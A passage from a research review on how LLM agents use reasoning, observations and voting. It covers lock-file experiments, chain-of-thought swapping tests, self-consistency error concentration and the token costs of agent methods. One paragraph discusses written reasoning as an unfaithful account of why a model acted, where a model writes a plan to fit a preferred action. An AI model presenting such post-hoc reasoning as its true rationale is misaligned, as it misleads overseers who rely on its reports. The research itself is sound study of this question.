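Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly went on acting on its old note. The note had been useful while it was true, but after the toggle it raised the number of unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The announcement was a new observation placed right before the decision, yet it changed very little. So a model can fail to use an observation in its context because it does too little computation, and it can also waste computation when it lacks an observation it needs.

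Fresh reasoning made both models respond to the toggle, but not reliably. Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had also toggled that file earlier, and the model's reasoning often treated the two events as one. In a rerun, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 when the prompt numbered the announcements and explained that each was a separate event. These labels added no information about the locks, and they had no clear effect when the model answered directly, so the improvement is hard to credit to either the better prompt or the written reasoning alone.

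### When accurate facts are not enough

Perhaps any extra text would have done as well, or perhaps the reasoning helped only by stating which files were locked. To find out, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decision points for each model and changed only the text that came just before the command. The table gives the number of attempts aimed at locked files, out of all attempts. (The researchers caution that these rates aren't directly comparable with those from full episodes.)

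| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

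The dots made no difference, as with Wei and colleagues' models. Fluent reasoning about the wrong episode did not help either, and it probably made Qwen3-8B perform worse.

The table of locks gave the model the fact that reasoning was supposed to work out, in plain words, immediately before the decision. Both models could read the table, since they answered almost perfectly when asked whether a given file was locked. Surprisingly, they still moved files that it listed as locked. The violation rate per attempt fell, but the models made far more attempts. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked files 18 times instead of 155 and moved them 148 times instead of 79, so its violations rose from 21 to 32.

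The table did worse than the model's own reasoning, which suggests that the agent lacked more than information. A good decision takes two steps, inferring the facts from the context and then choosing an action that respects the rules given those facts. The equation doesn't show the second step because the ideal decision-maker does both without effort, but these models often failed at that step. When Qwen3-8B worked without reasoning in full episodes, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last stated value was "locked", with no toggle since. In those cases, the model had the fact in its context without needing to reconstruct it, but didn't apply the rule.

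Similarly, without fresh reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B committed 24 violations in 400 decisions when its old notes were cut to only the sentences that stated a lock value. It committed 8 when the notes were cut to only the sentences that combined a lock value with a word about what to do, such as "move" or "check".

This doesn't mean that reasoning is more important than facts in general. None of the five versions combined the table with reasoning, as a sensible designer would, and a table after an empty space for reasoning is an odd format that may never have appeared in the models' training data. Chen and Chen's true hints about where an object was, described in the previous section, doubled a small model's success. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can act on a location directly but has to apply a rule to a lock value first.

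### Whether the written reasoning causes the action

An agent could choose its action internally and then write reasoning to match. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in the word giving the starting state of one log file's lock. They had the model reason about each history and then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the file when it was locked. With reasoning written for the version in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The counts were almost the same when the file really was unlocked (45 and 41). Once the reasoning was fixed, changing the history altered whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs, so the action followed the reasoning even when it contradicted the facts in the prompt.

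The researchers also tried a smaller edit, in which they reversed only the reasoning's explicit statements about the file's lock. In all but one pair, this made no difference to whether the agent moved the file. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent didn't. The agent therefore seems to have acted on the plan at the end of the reasoning, not on the facts meant to support it.

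When Qwen3.5-9B had the harder task of working out the current lock from a toggle, its own reasoning cut moves of locked files from 98 to 7 in 303 pairs. But correct moves of unlocked files barely changed (13 without reasoning and 12 with it), and swapping the reasoning had little effect. Reasoning seems to have made the model more cautious in this case, but no better at telling whether a file was locked.

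Both models are small and come from one developer, and the task is tiny. The comparison between reasoning and answering directly also doesn't hold computation fixed, although the dots suggest that extra tokens alone weren't the cause.

### What training moves into the prompt

The Qwen models had no special training for the file task. Many agents are trained on their tasks, and reasoning may then add less. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before acting in ALFWorld, in the science experiments of ScienceWorld, and in BFCL, a test of calling software functions. At successive stages of training, they had the model choose an action twice in the same situation. The model chose the "CoT action" after written reasoning. For the "prompt action", they began the model's response with the marker that introduces an action,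 so it had to name one immediately.

During training, the action chosen after chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning and the action chosen without it improved in parallel. The CoT action stayed better throughout, but its lead didn't grow, either on held-out examples from the training tasks or on unseen tasks. The two actions also agreed more and more often. If training had mainly taught the models to reason better, the CoT action's lead should have grown. The models therefore kept a large part of what they gained from training on written reasoning even when they wrote none.

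This fits the information argument well. The facts were already in the context, and training seems to let a model draw more conclusions from them in one pass. The prompts may have made this easy. The ALFWorld prompts listed every action the game would accept, and Chen and Chen's script showed that this list can reveal where an object is.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with a random piece that supported a different action. As training went on, the models increasingly ignored the replacement and kept to the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone. In the swapping experiment, by contrast, the agent followed the reasoning almost every time. Differences between the experiments may explain the different results. Mouseli and Moayedi's swapped reasoning fitted its new history in all but one word, whereas a random piece would often have been plainly out of place,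 and Liu and colleagues also cut the random pieces short. The models in the file task also had no trained routine to fall back on. Written reasoning probably has less influence on an action when the prompt already strongly favours another one.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the length of agents' prompts. When their models produced an action, nearly 80% of the attention (the weights a transformer gives to earlier tokens) went to the prompt, and so did most of the training signal. On MATH, GPQA and a set of medical questions, where prompts are short, agreement between the two kinds of answer hardly rose during training. Another possible reason, based on the theorems on intermediate steps, is that a maths problem may need more sequential steps than one pass can provide.

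The researchers also tried to weaken the shortcut by training the model only on the reasoning, not the action, in 30% of the training examples. Results on unfamiliar tasks improved in most settings. With reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B rose from 86% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 40% to 44% on ScienceWorld and from 63% to 69% on BFCL. These modest gains suggest that an agent does somewhat better on a new kind of task when it relies less on the shortcut.

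This evidence does not show that written reasoning gives a true account of why a model acted. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as an important part of the process that leads to an answer, but not as a faithful explanation of the computation behind it. Turpin and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, showed that a model's explanation can leave out the feature of the prompt that drove its decision. Cox and colleagues, cited by Mouseli and Moayedi, found that researchers can sometimes read a model's answer from its internal states before it begins to reason. Mouseli and Moayedi's own swapping experiment established that the text influenced the action, but not what led the model to write that text. A model could lean towards an action, write a plan that suits it, and then follow the plan. Editing that plan would change what the agent did, even though someone reading it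 could be wrong about why the agent acted.

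## When voting corrects errors and when it repeats them

If an agent mostly acts on the reasoning it has just written, a flawed chain of thought will usually produce a wrong answer. A vote over many chains can correct these mistakes if they lead to different wrong answers, but not if most of them lead to the same one.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines the extreme case, a self-consistent error, as a wrong greedy answer with the same meaning as all 15 further samples. Voting cannot correct such an error or reveal it through disagreement, because the samples all agree.

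Runs can agree on a wrong answer simply because the model favours it on that question. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this alone explains the agreement behind wrong votes. They estimated how often a model gave each answer to a question, then simulated independent draws at those rates. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, and variation between their runs could account for the remaining agreement.

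### Counting how often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the problem with a collision index. Take a problem p on which n samples are wrong, and let n_a be the number that give a particular wrong answer a. Then

C(p) = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

C is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are right. If the six wrong answers all differ, C = 0 and the right answer wins with two votes. If four of them agree and the other two are each unique, C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4, and the wrong answer wins by four votes to two. If all six agree, C = 1.

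The index ignores the right answers. A model can therefore become more accurate while the errors it still makes coincide more often.

### One model with reasoning on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would mix the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training. Althoubi avoided this by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. Two Olmo-3 models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that don't served as a wider check. Each of the eight set-ups answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

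The problems came from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA-Diamond, AMC (an easier maths contest) and MMLU-Pro (questions with ten options). The Qwen3 models wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem with reasoning off and about 6,300 with it on. They probably still wrote out some working with reasoning off, so the comparison is closer to short versus long reasoning than to no reasoning versus some.

The table gives the average collision index and the share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's samples were right.

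| Benchmark | Qwen3 model | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
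| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

Wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, because they reuse two models and the same problems. For four of the ten, the 95% interval includes zero, so the evidence rests on all ten changing in the same direction.

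Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, and harder problems might produce more uniform mistakes. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems on which a model made at least two errors in each mode. One comparison had too few such problems, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124, so differences in which problems the model got wrong explain little of the effect.

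The models also gave fewer distinct answers with reasoning on, for example 339 instead of 522 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence, because the counts include correct answers, and a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer distinct answers anyway.

Althoubi doesn't establish why reasoning has this effect. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning removes slips, which lead to different wrong answers across samples, but leaves misunderstandings, which tend to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. When Wei and colleagues read LaMDA's incorrect reasoning chains, they found roughly equal numbers of slips and misunderstandings.

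The pattern was less consistent across model families. On MATH-500, every set-up with reasoning had a higher index than every set-up without it. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the set-up with reasoning had the higher index in 14 of 16 pairings.

### Why the gains from voting look unequal

If reasoning leads samples to make the same errors, voting should help reasoning models less, and this appears to be the case on MATH-500. Voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points for the four set-ups with reasoning and 3.5 points for the four without.

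This comparison misleads because the reasoning models had far less room to improve. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points, however well voting works. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the available headroom:

(accuracy with 8 samples − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

With reasoning on, voting raised Qwen3-8B's score from 94.8% to 96.4%, a gain of 1.6 of the 5.2 points available, or 31%. With reasoning off, voting raised it from 84.4% to 89.4%, a gain of 5.0 of the 15.6 points available, or 32%. On average, the reasoning and non-reasoning groups each gained a quarter of the points available to them. On the other four benchmarks together, the reasoning group gained a larger share, 16% compared with 9%.

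The near-exact match on MATH-500 is partly luck. Each reasoning model gains three to eight problems there. Headroom also counts problems that a model never gets right, which voting cannot fix.

According to Althoubi, reasoning has two opposing effects on the vote. When more than half of the samples are right, the right answer wins however the errors are distributed, so the distribution matters only on problems where a model is mostly wrong. On those problems, reasoning made the samples give the same wrong answer more often, which hurts the vote, but it also reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average.

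Some direct evidence of the harm comes from problems where at least one sample was right but fewer than half were. On these, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Reasoning models also did worse in both Qwen3 pairs, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance. On problems that a model mostly got right, voting chose a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

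### Harm on most problems, gain on average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting over 64 samples gave lower expected accuracy than a single sample on most of the 198 problems in GPQA-Diamond. Voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's expected accuracy on 56.6% of them and Llama-3-8B's on 65.7%. Neither is a reasoning model.

Yet voting raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting each of six problems right and a 60% chance on each of four others. A single sample scores 36% on average. If a large vote always returns the model's most common answer, and that answer is wrong on the six and right on the four, the score rises to 40%. The average rises because voting adds 40 points on each of the four problems and takes away only 20 on each of the six.

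With 64 samples, a vote nearly always returns the model's most likely answer, so it does harm on every problem where that answer is wrong but the right one sometimes appears. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the problems, so harm on 57% is about what its low accuracy implies. The finding shows that an average can hide losses, but it isn't a reason to stop voting if the aim is to get the most right answers.

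However, the average gain was not reliable. Bahuguna set aside 151 of the problems and fixed predictions about them in advance. On these, voting did harm on 60.3% of problems for Qwen and left its average accuracy unchanged at 31.8%. Llama's single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it is a poor test of how voting affects real reasoning.

Voting can also lower average accuracy. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4 on questions about videos, compared with 78.5 for a single ordinary call. The runs systematically misread videos in the same ways, such as by counting one person twice across two shots, so at least two of the three often made the same mistake.

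### Very weak and very strong models

Voting can fail for the opposite reason when a model is so weak that all its answers scatter, including the right ones. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one greedy answer with a vote among five answers for models of up to a billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500. Voting corrected 4% to 12.5% of the answers and spoiled 3% to 10.5%. It raised accuracy in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, the accuracy of a compressed version of Qwen-2.5-0.5B fell from 12.5% to 9.5% because the vote corrected 8 of 200 answers and spoiled 14.

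In 80–90% of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. A win that narrow is close to chance, and in roughly half of these cases the right answer was among the five but lost. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious remedy, although they tested only five. More samples should still help where the right answer is slightly more likely than any other.

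Voting has little to correct when strong models are tested on easy benchmarks. Chiyan Loo tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. On HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples, at about 20 times the cost. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

Loo concludes that voting has become wasteful and may do harm. The results support the first claim better than the second. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is one more correct answer. Its accuracy on MATH-500 dipped slightly beyond 15 samples, which could easily be chance. Loo also had a second model read the responses and pick the most consistent answer, rather than counting votes. Chen and colleagues had already found that a model can get worse at this as the number of candidates grows.

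Although the gain was only 1.6 points, it removed four-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors, cutting its error rate from 2% to 0.4%. Most of that improvement came from the first three samples. Whether it's worth the money depends on how serious an error would be.

### Whether anything beats a plain vote

Weighting votes by confidence should help if right answers have higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. Althoubi tested six signals from the model's own output, including token probabilities, response length and the number of hedging words, and a seventh method that combined them. Across eight set-ups and five benchmarks, this gave 280 comparisons with a plain vote over eight samples. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected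 by chance.

The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting may therefore help slightly, but the average improvement on the 500 problems of MATH-500 was about 0.15 percentage points, which is too small to detect reliably with a test of this size.

For Qwen3-8B, a higher probability on the answer tokens went with right answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. A long chain of thought has usually settled the answer before the model writes it, so the probability may reflect how strongly that reasoning favored the answer.

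Bahuguna found similar commitment in Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't trained to reason at length. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. Across all questions, right answers were somewhat more likely than wrong ones to have a very wide margin (82% against 76%). But voting compares samples for the same question, and among those Bahuguna detected no difference in margin between right and wrong answers.

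Two differences may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose confidence weighting reduced the number of samples needed. First, their method has the model reassess each response, while Althoubi's signals need no extra run of the model. The reassessment may well provide information about the answer that the probabilities from the first pass don't. Second, their claim is about needing fewer samples to reach the same accuracy, which a method can achieve without raising the accuracy that a large vote eventually reaches.

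Length has stronger support than the null results would suggest. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, give shorter responses more weight, because long chains are more often wrong. If l is a response's length in standard deviations from the average, its starting weight is

1 / (1 + e^l)

A response one standard deviation shorter than average initially counts for 0.73 of a vote, and one a standard deviation longer counts for 0.27. The method then adjusts these weights as it works through the questions, treating the winner of each unweighted vote as the correct answer.

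Length weighting raised average accuracy over plain voting from 57.1% to 58.9% in one set of tests, from 71.8% to 73.7% in another and from 56.7% to 62.4% in a third. The last gain is large, but the plain-vote scores in that set came from another team's paper, so differences in how the two teams ran the models may have contributed. Results also varied widely on small exams, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus dropped from 93.3% to 79.4% on one half of the 2025 AIME. In tests where Parascandolo and colleagues generated the responses themselves, length weighting still had the highest average for every number of samples from three to ten. It seems to improve accuracy modestly on some tasks, and trying it takes very little effort.

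All these methods choose among answers that the model has already given. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three open reasoning models answered 150 competition maths questions, with 16 responses per vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector would have left most of the errors in place.

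Ma and Zhang then tried overriding the vote with new answers. They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. With R rescues and D regressions in N cases, accuracy changes by

ΔA = (R − D)/N

They generated eight further attempts and replaced the voted answer only if at least five agreed on a different one. They also tried thresholds of six, seven and eight.

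Eight more chains of thought from the same model changed only 1% of answers at the loosest threshold, raising accuracy by 0.7 points, and changed none at thresholds of seven and eight. When the vote was wrong, the new chains usually split among several answers or repeated the mistake.

Results were better when the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer and a computer ran them. At a threshold of five, this produced 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. At six, it produced 2.6 rescues and no regressions. A program's output comes from outside the model, so it counts as an observation, even though it adds no facts beyond those in the problem. Ma and Zhang also had one model, gpt-oss-20b, predict what its programs would print instead of running them. At the threshold they used for this test, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never overrode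 the vote. The improvement came from only five questions, but it suggests that running the programs matters, as well as writing them.

A second model produced the most rescues when it was more accurate than the first, about nine per 100 cases at a threshold of five. But using the more accurate model alone did at least as well. When DeepSeek's R1-8B was the first model, the combination scored lower than a vote over the stronger second model's eight responses alone, even though the combination used 16 more responses.

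Adding more models to the vote doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote had no way of telling which one. (Nobody knows the best model until the answers are in, so the comparison slightly flatters the single model.)

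### Agreement as evidence of correctness

Agreement among samples shows that a model strongly favours one answer in a given context. Agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct when the model's most common answers are more often right for that kind of question.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement and correctness were positively correlated in all twelve comparisons, but the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA-Diamond results. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results and 52% of all results, so answers with high agreement were only slightly more likely to be correct than answers overall.

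The students did not ask GPT-4.1 for a chain of thought in those runs, so this was not quite self-consistency as Wang and colleagues designed it. When they asked the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason first, agreement was more informative, but its majority answers were still wrong 28% of the time at high agreement, compared with 42% overall.

Ding also tried three newer Claude models on 48 of the questions, with ten samples each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 36%. Their overall scores, 63% and 58%, were well below the 77% that o1 reached on the full benchmark in 2024, so the questions or the set-up may have been unusual. Some answer keys also appeared to be wrong, which would make a model that consistently gave the right answer look confidently mistaken.

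Part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of the questions, and that of GPT-4.1's on 56%. If a model prefers a particular letter, that preference affects all fifty samples drawn with the same ordering. Shuffling the options between samples would at least keep the preference from favoring the same answer every time.

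Agreement is better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a test mixes easy and hard problems. Althoubi measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% being chance. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the figure was 92% on MATH-500 and 74% on GPQA-Diamond. A learned combination of six signals, including agreement, did no better on average than agreement alone on benchmarks it hadn't been fitted to.

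Lucky guesses limit what any such signal can do. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then

a = K + (1 − K)c

so K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions where it chose a valid option, which gives K = 18%. On this model, more than half of its right answers were lucky. No signal from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the best possible figure is 73.5%, and agreement reached 60.5%.

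Reasoning may make agreement less useful for detecting errors, as one would expect if it makes errors coincide. For both Qwen3 models, agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly better with reasoning off. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the figures were 95% with reasoning off and 92% with it on. The difference wasn't consistent across individual benchmarks, and it disappeared in the comparison between model families.

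Agreement is more reliable for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped once the samples agreed needed an average of 20 samples instead of 50 and made no more errors than the full vote. Bahuguna tested a similar rule that accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the first eight votes and otherwise took a full vote of 64. With Qwen2.5-7B, this rule used 63% of the samples and scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for the full vote. But when at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

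## Whether to think longer, vote more or look again

Stopping a vote early saves computation that an agent can use elsewhere. For the same number of tokens, the Lisbon traveller's agent could work through its sums at greater length, cast more votes between the Alba and the Brisa, or open another booking page. Only opening the page can add a fact missing from the context, but the agent may already have every fact it needs.

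### What each option costs

An agent that takes h steps and samples n candidate actions at each step processes about

B = Σ_{t=1}^{h} n(L_t + r)

tokens, where L_t is the length of the context at step t and r is the number of tokens the model writes for each candidate. Longer reasoning raises r, voting raises n, and further interaction raises h.

Suppose the context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each result, and the model writes 200 tokens per step. Six steps then take 28,200 tokens, counting both those read and those written. Doubling the reasoning adds only 1,200 tokens if the program drops old thoughts from the context, while two more steps add 17,400 and sampling three candidates at every step adds 56,400. Real bills differ because written tokens usually cost more than read ones and servers reuse earlier computation.

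### Web tasks on a shared budget

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the three options on 62 WebArena tasks, using Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six. It succeeded 14.8% of the time when it named its actions directly and 23.8% when it wrote a chain of thought before each one. The researchers then gave the reasoning agent more computation in three ways.

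- **Think longer.** After the model's first reasoning at each step, the program added a phrase such as "Wait, let me think deeper" and had it continue, up to four times.
- **Vote.** The model proposed three, five or seven actions at each step, and the program carried out the most common.
- **Look again.** When the agent declared the task finished, the program asked it to check the page and reconsider, and let it go on acting.

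Repeatedly asking the agent to check raised its success rate to at least 28%. With a similar number of tokens, longer thinking and voting each added less than three percentage points. Longer thinking levelled off at about 26%, and voting gained the least while using the most tokens. Forcing the agent to think longer changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly by reordering subtasks, while asking it to check changed its action about 25% of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that gathering new information is a better use of tokens than thinking more about old information.

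The evidence for this is thin. A gain of five points is about three tasks out of 62. The researchers averaged three runs, but the difference between two such averages could still have a standard error of up to 4.5 points. The gaps were also smaller when they applied each method only once, with scores of 26.1% for a check, 25.0% for a vote and 24.8% for forced thinking. A check and a vote together scored 27.4%, a gain of 3.55 points, which is exactly the sum of their separate gains (2.33 and 1.22), although the researchers write that combining the methods didn't add their gains together.

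The check also invited the agent to reason more, since its prompt said "Let's pause, check the web page, and think again". In one case, the agent had stopped after finding the right address in an address book. When asked to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and did so. The task was already in its context, so rereading it helped. Timing may matter as well, since a check comes just before a mistake becomes final, while forced thinking comes at every step, even when there is nothing to reconsider. A cleaner test would add the same thought at the end and forbid further action.

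The largest gain in the experiment, nine points, came from having the agent reason at all. A longer template that asked for a summary, a plan, a verification and a list of candidate actions scored 23.3%, no better than a simple one. The comparison is therefore about what to add next to an agent that already reasons a little.

Repeated checking could also do harm. The agent sometimes abandoned a right answer, and its success on map tasks fell. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of agents, provides more evidence in favour of checking. On three benchmarks, agents that used tools to verify their results, for instance by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and an agent that is already doing well may have more to verify.

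### Training an agent to keep looking

Shen and colleagues trained Gemma for longer interaction because prompting an agent only when it finishes can't teach it to turn back halfway through a task. They let the model attempt many tasks, kept the successful trajectories and trained the model to imitate them.

The limit on the number of steps made a large difference. With a limit of five, the agent learned quickly but then stopped too early, even when it had more steps available. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly, because a trajectory can succeed despite some useless clicks, and the training rewarded those clicks too. The researchers' method, called TTI (test-time interaction), raises the limit from one round i to the next:

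h_i = min(h_min · i, h_max)

With a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, the limit is 10 in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from the third onward. The table shows success rates on WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites.

| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
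| Rising limit (TTI) | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebArena, training with a short step limit accounts for 5.5 of the 7.8 points gained, so raising the limit during training added only 2.3. On WebVoyager, raising the limit added 5.7 of the 9.0 points gained. An agent allowed 30 steps from the start did worse on WebVoyager than one with no training, because it explored aimlessly.

As the limit rose, the agent searched and went back more often, and wrote less reasoning per step. In one task, the agent had to find the baking temperature for a well-reviewed apple pie. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found. Later in training, it gave up on a recipe hidden behind a pop-up, tried another that listed no temperature, and went back to the list to find a third.

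Looking further didn't always help. The TTI agent scored 48.3% on Amazon tasks and 45.2% on GitHub tasks, while the agent trained with ten steps scored 74.1% and 70.9%. The TTI agent tended to leave these sites and search elsewhere instead of using their own filters. Like Mouseli and Moayedi's agents, it also had the right fact in one case but didn't act on it. It needed a repository from 2022, found one from 2021, wrote that this one didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

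### The price of a correct answer

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) measured the cost of several additions to ReAct. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had the same simple Wikipedia search as in 2022, or a calculator for GSM8K. Each trajectory had at most seven steps. The study compared a single ReAct trajectory with four alternatives.

- **Vote:** three trajectories and the most common answer.
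- **Synthesis:** three trajectories, after which the model reads them all and writes a final answer. The study labels this CoT-SC, but it isn't a vote.
- **Review:** one trajectory, after which the model checks it and may correct the answer, without any new search.
- **Reflexion:** up to seven attempts. After each failure, the agent criticises what it did and writes a plan for the next attempt.

The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per question, over three runs.

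| Method | HotpotQA | Tokens | FEVER | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.3% | 9,162 | 62.2% | 3,508 | 75.7% | 3,720 |
| Review | 39.2% | 12,399 | 63.7% | 5,996 | 85.9% | 4,752 |
| Vote | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63.3% | 10,752 | 79.2% | 11,434 |
| Synthesis | 42.8% | 35,398 | 66.7% | 15,037 | 87.7% | 13,945 |
| Reflexion | 46.0% | 46,567 | 78.4% | 18,715 | 84.7% | 5,676 |

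The Reflexion scores are not comparable with the others because the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped if they matched, which no deployed agent could do. FEVER has only three labels, so an agent that gets seven attempts and is told each time that its last answer was wrong can find many of the right answers by elimination. Even with this help, many retries achieved nothing. In one run, the agent got stuck on the same answer in two-thirds of the most expensive HotpotQA failures.

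One way to compare the other methods is by cost per correct answer, which is tokens per question divided by accuracy. On HotpotQA, this is about 24,000 tokens for ReAct and 63,000 for the vote. ReAct has the lowest cost per correct answer on all three benchmarks, but that doesn't settle whether extra accuracy is worth buying. For that, we need the cost of each additional correct answer:

(T_1 − T_0) / (a_1 − a_0)

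where T is tokens per question, a is accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the cheaper and the dearer method. The vote on HotpotQA cost about 306,000 tokens for each correct answer it added to ReAct's. On GSM8K, a review cost only about 10,000. Going from a review to synthesis there cost another 511,000 tokens per additional correct answer, a poor bargain that the averages hide.

Simhadri concludes that repeated runs help when a task mainly needs reasoning, but tend to reproduce the same failures when the hard part is using tools. The plain vote doesn't fit this account, because it gained 6.1 points on HotpotQA and only 3.5 on GSM8K, at about three times ReAct's cost on both. Its 1.1-point gain on FEVER is well within the variation between runs. The large gains on GSM8K came from synthesis and review, in which the model read finished work. A review of one trajectory came within 1.8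 points of a synthesis of three, so rereading seems to have helped more than sampling.

The base agent was also weak. The study turned off Gemini's built-in thinking and capped each response at 512 tokens. The agent scored 75.7% on GSM8K, barely above the 74.4% that PaLM-540B reached with majority voting in 2022. The final review may have helped partly because it gave the model its first chance to work through the problem outside the ReAct format.

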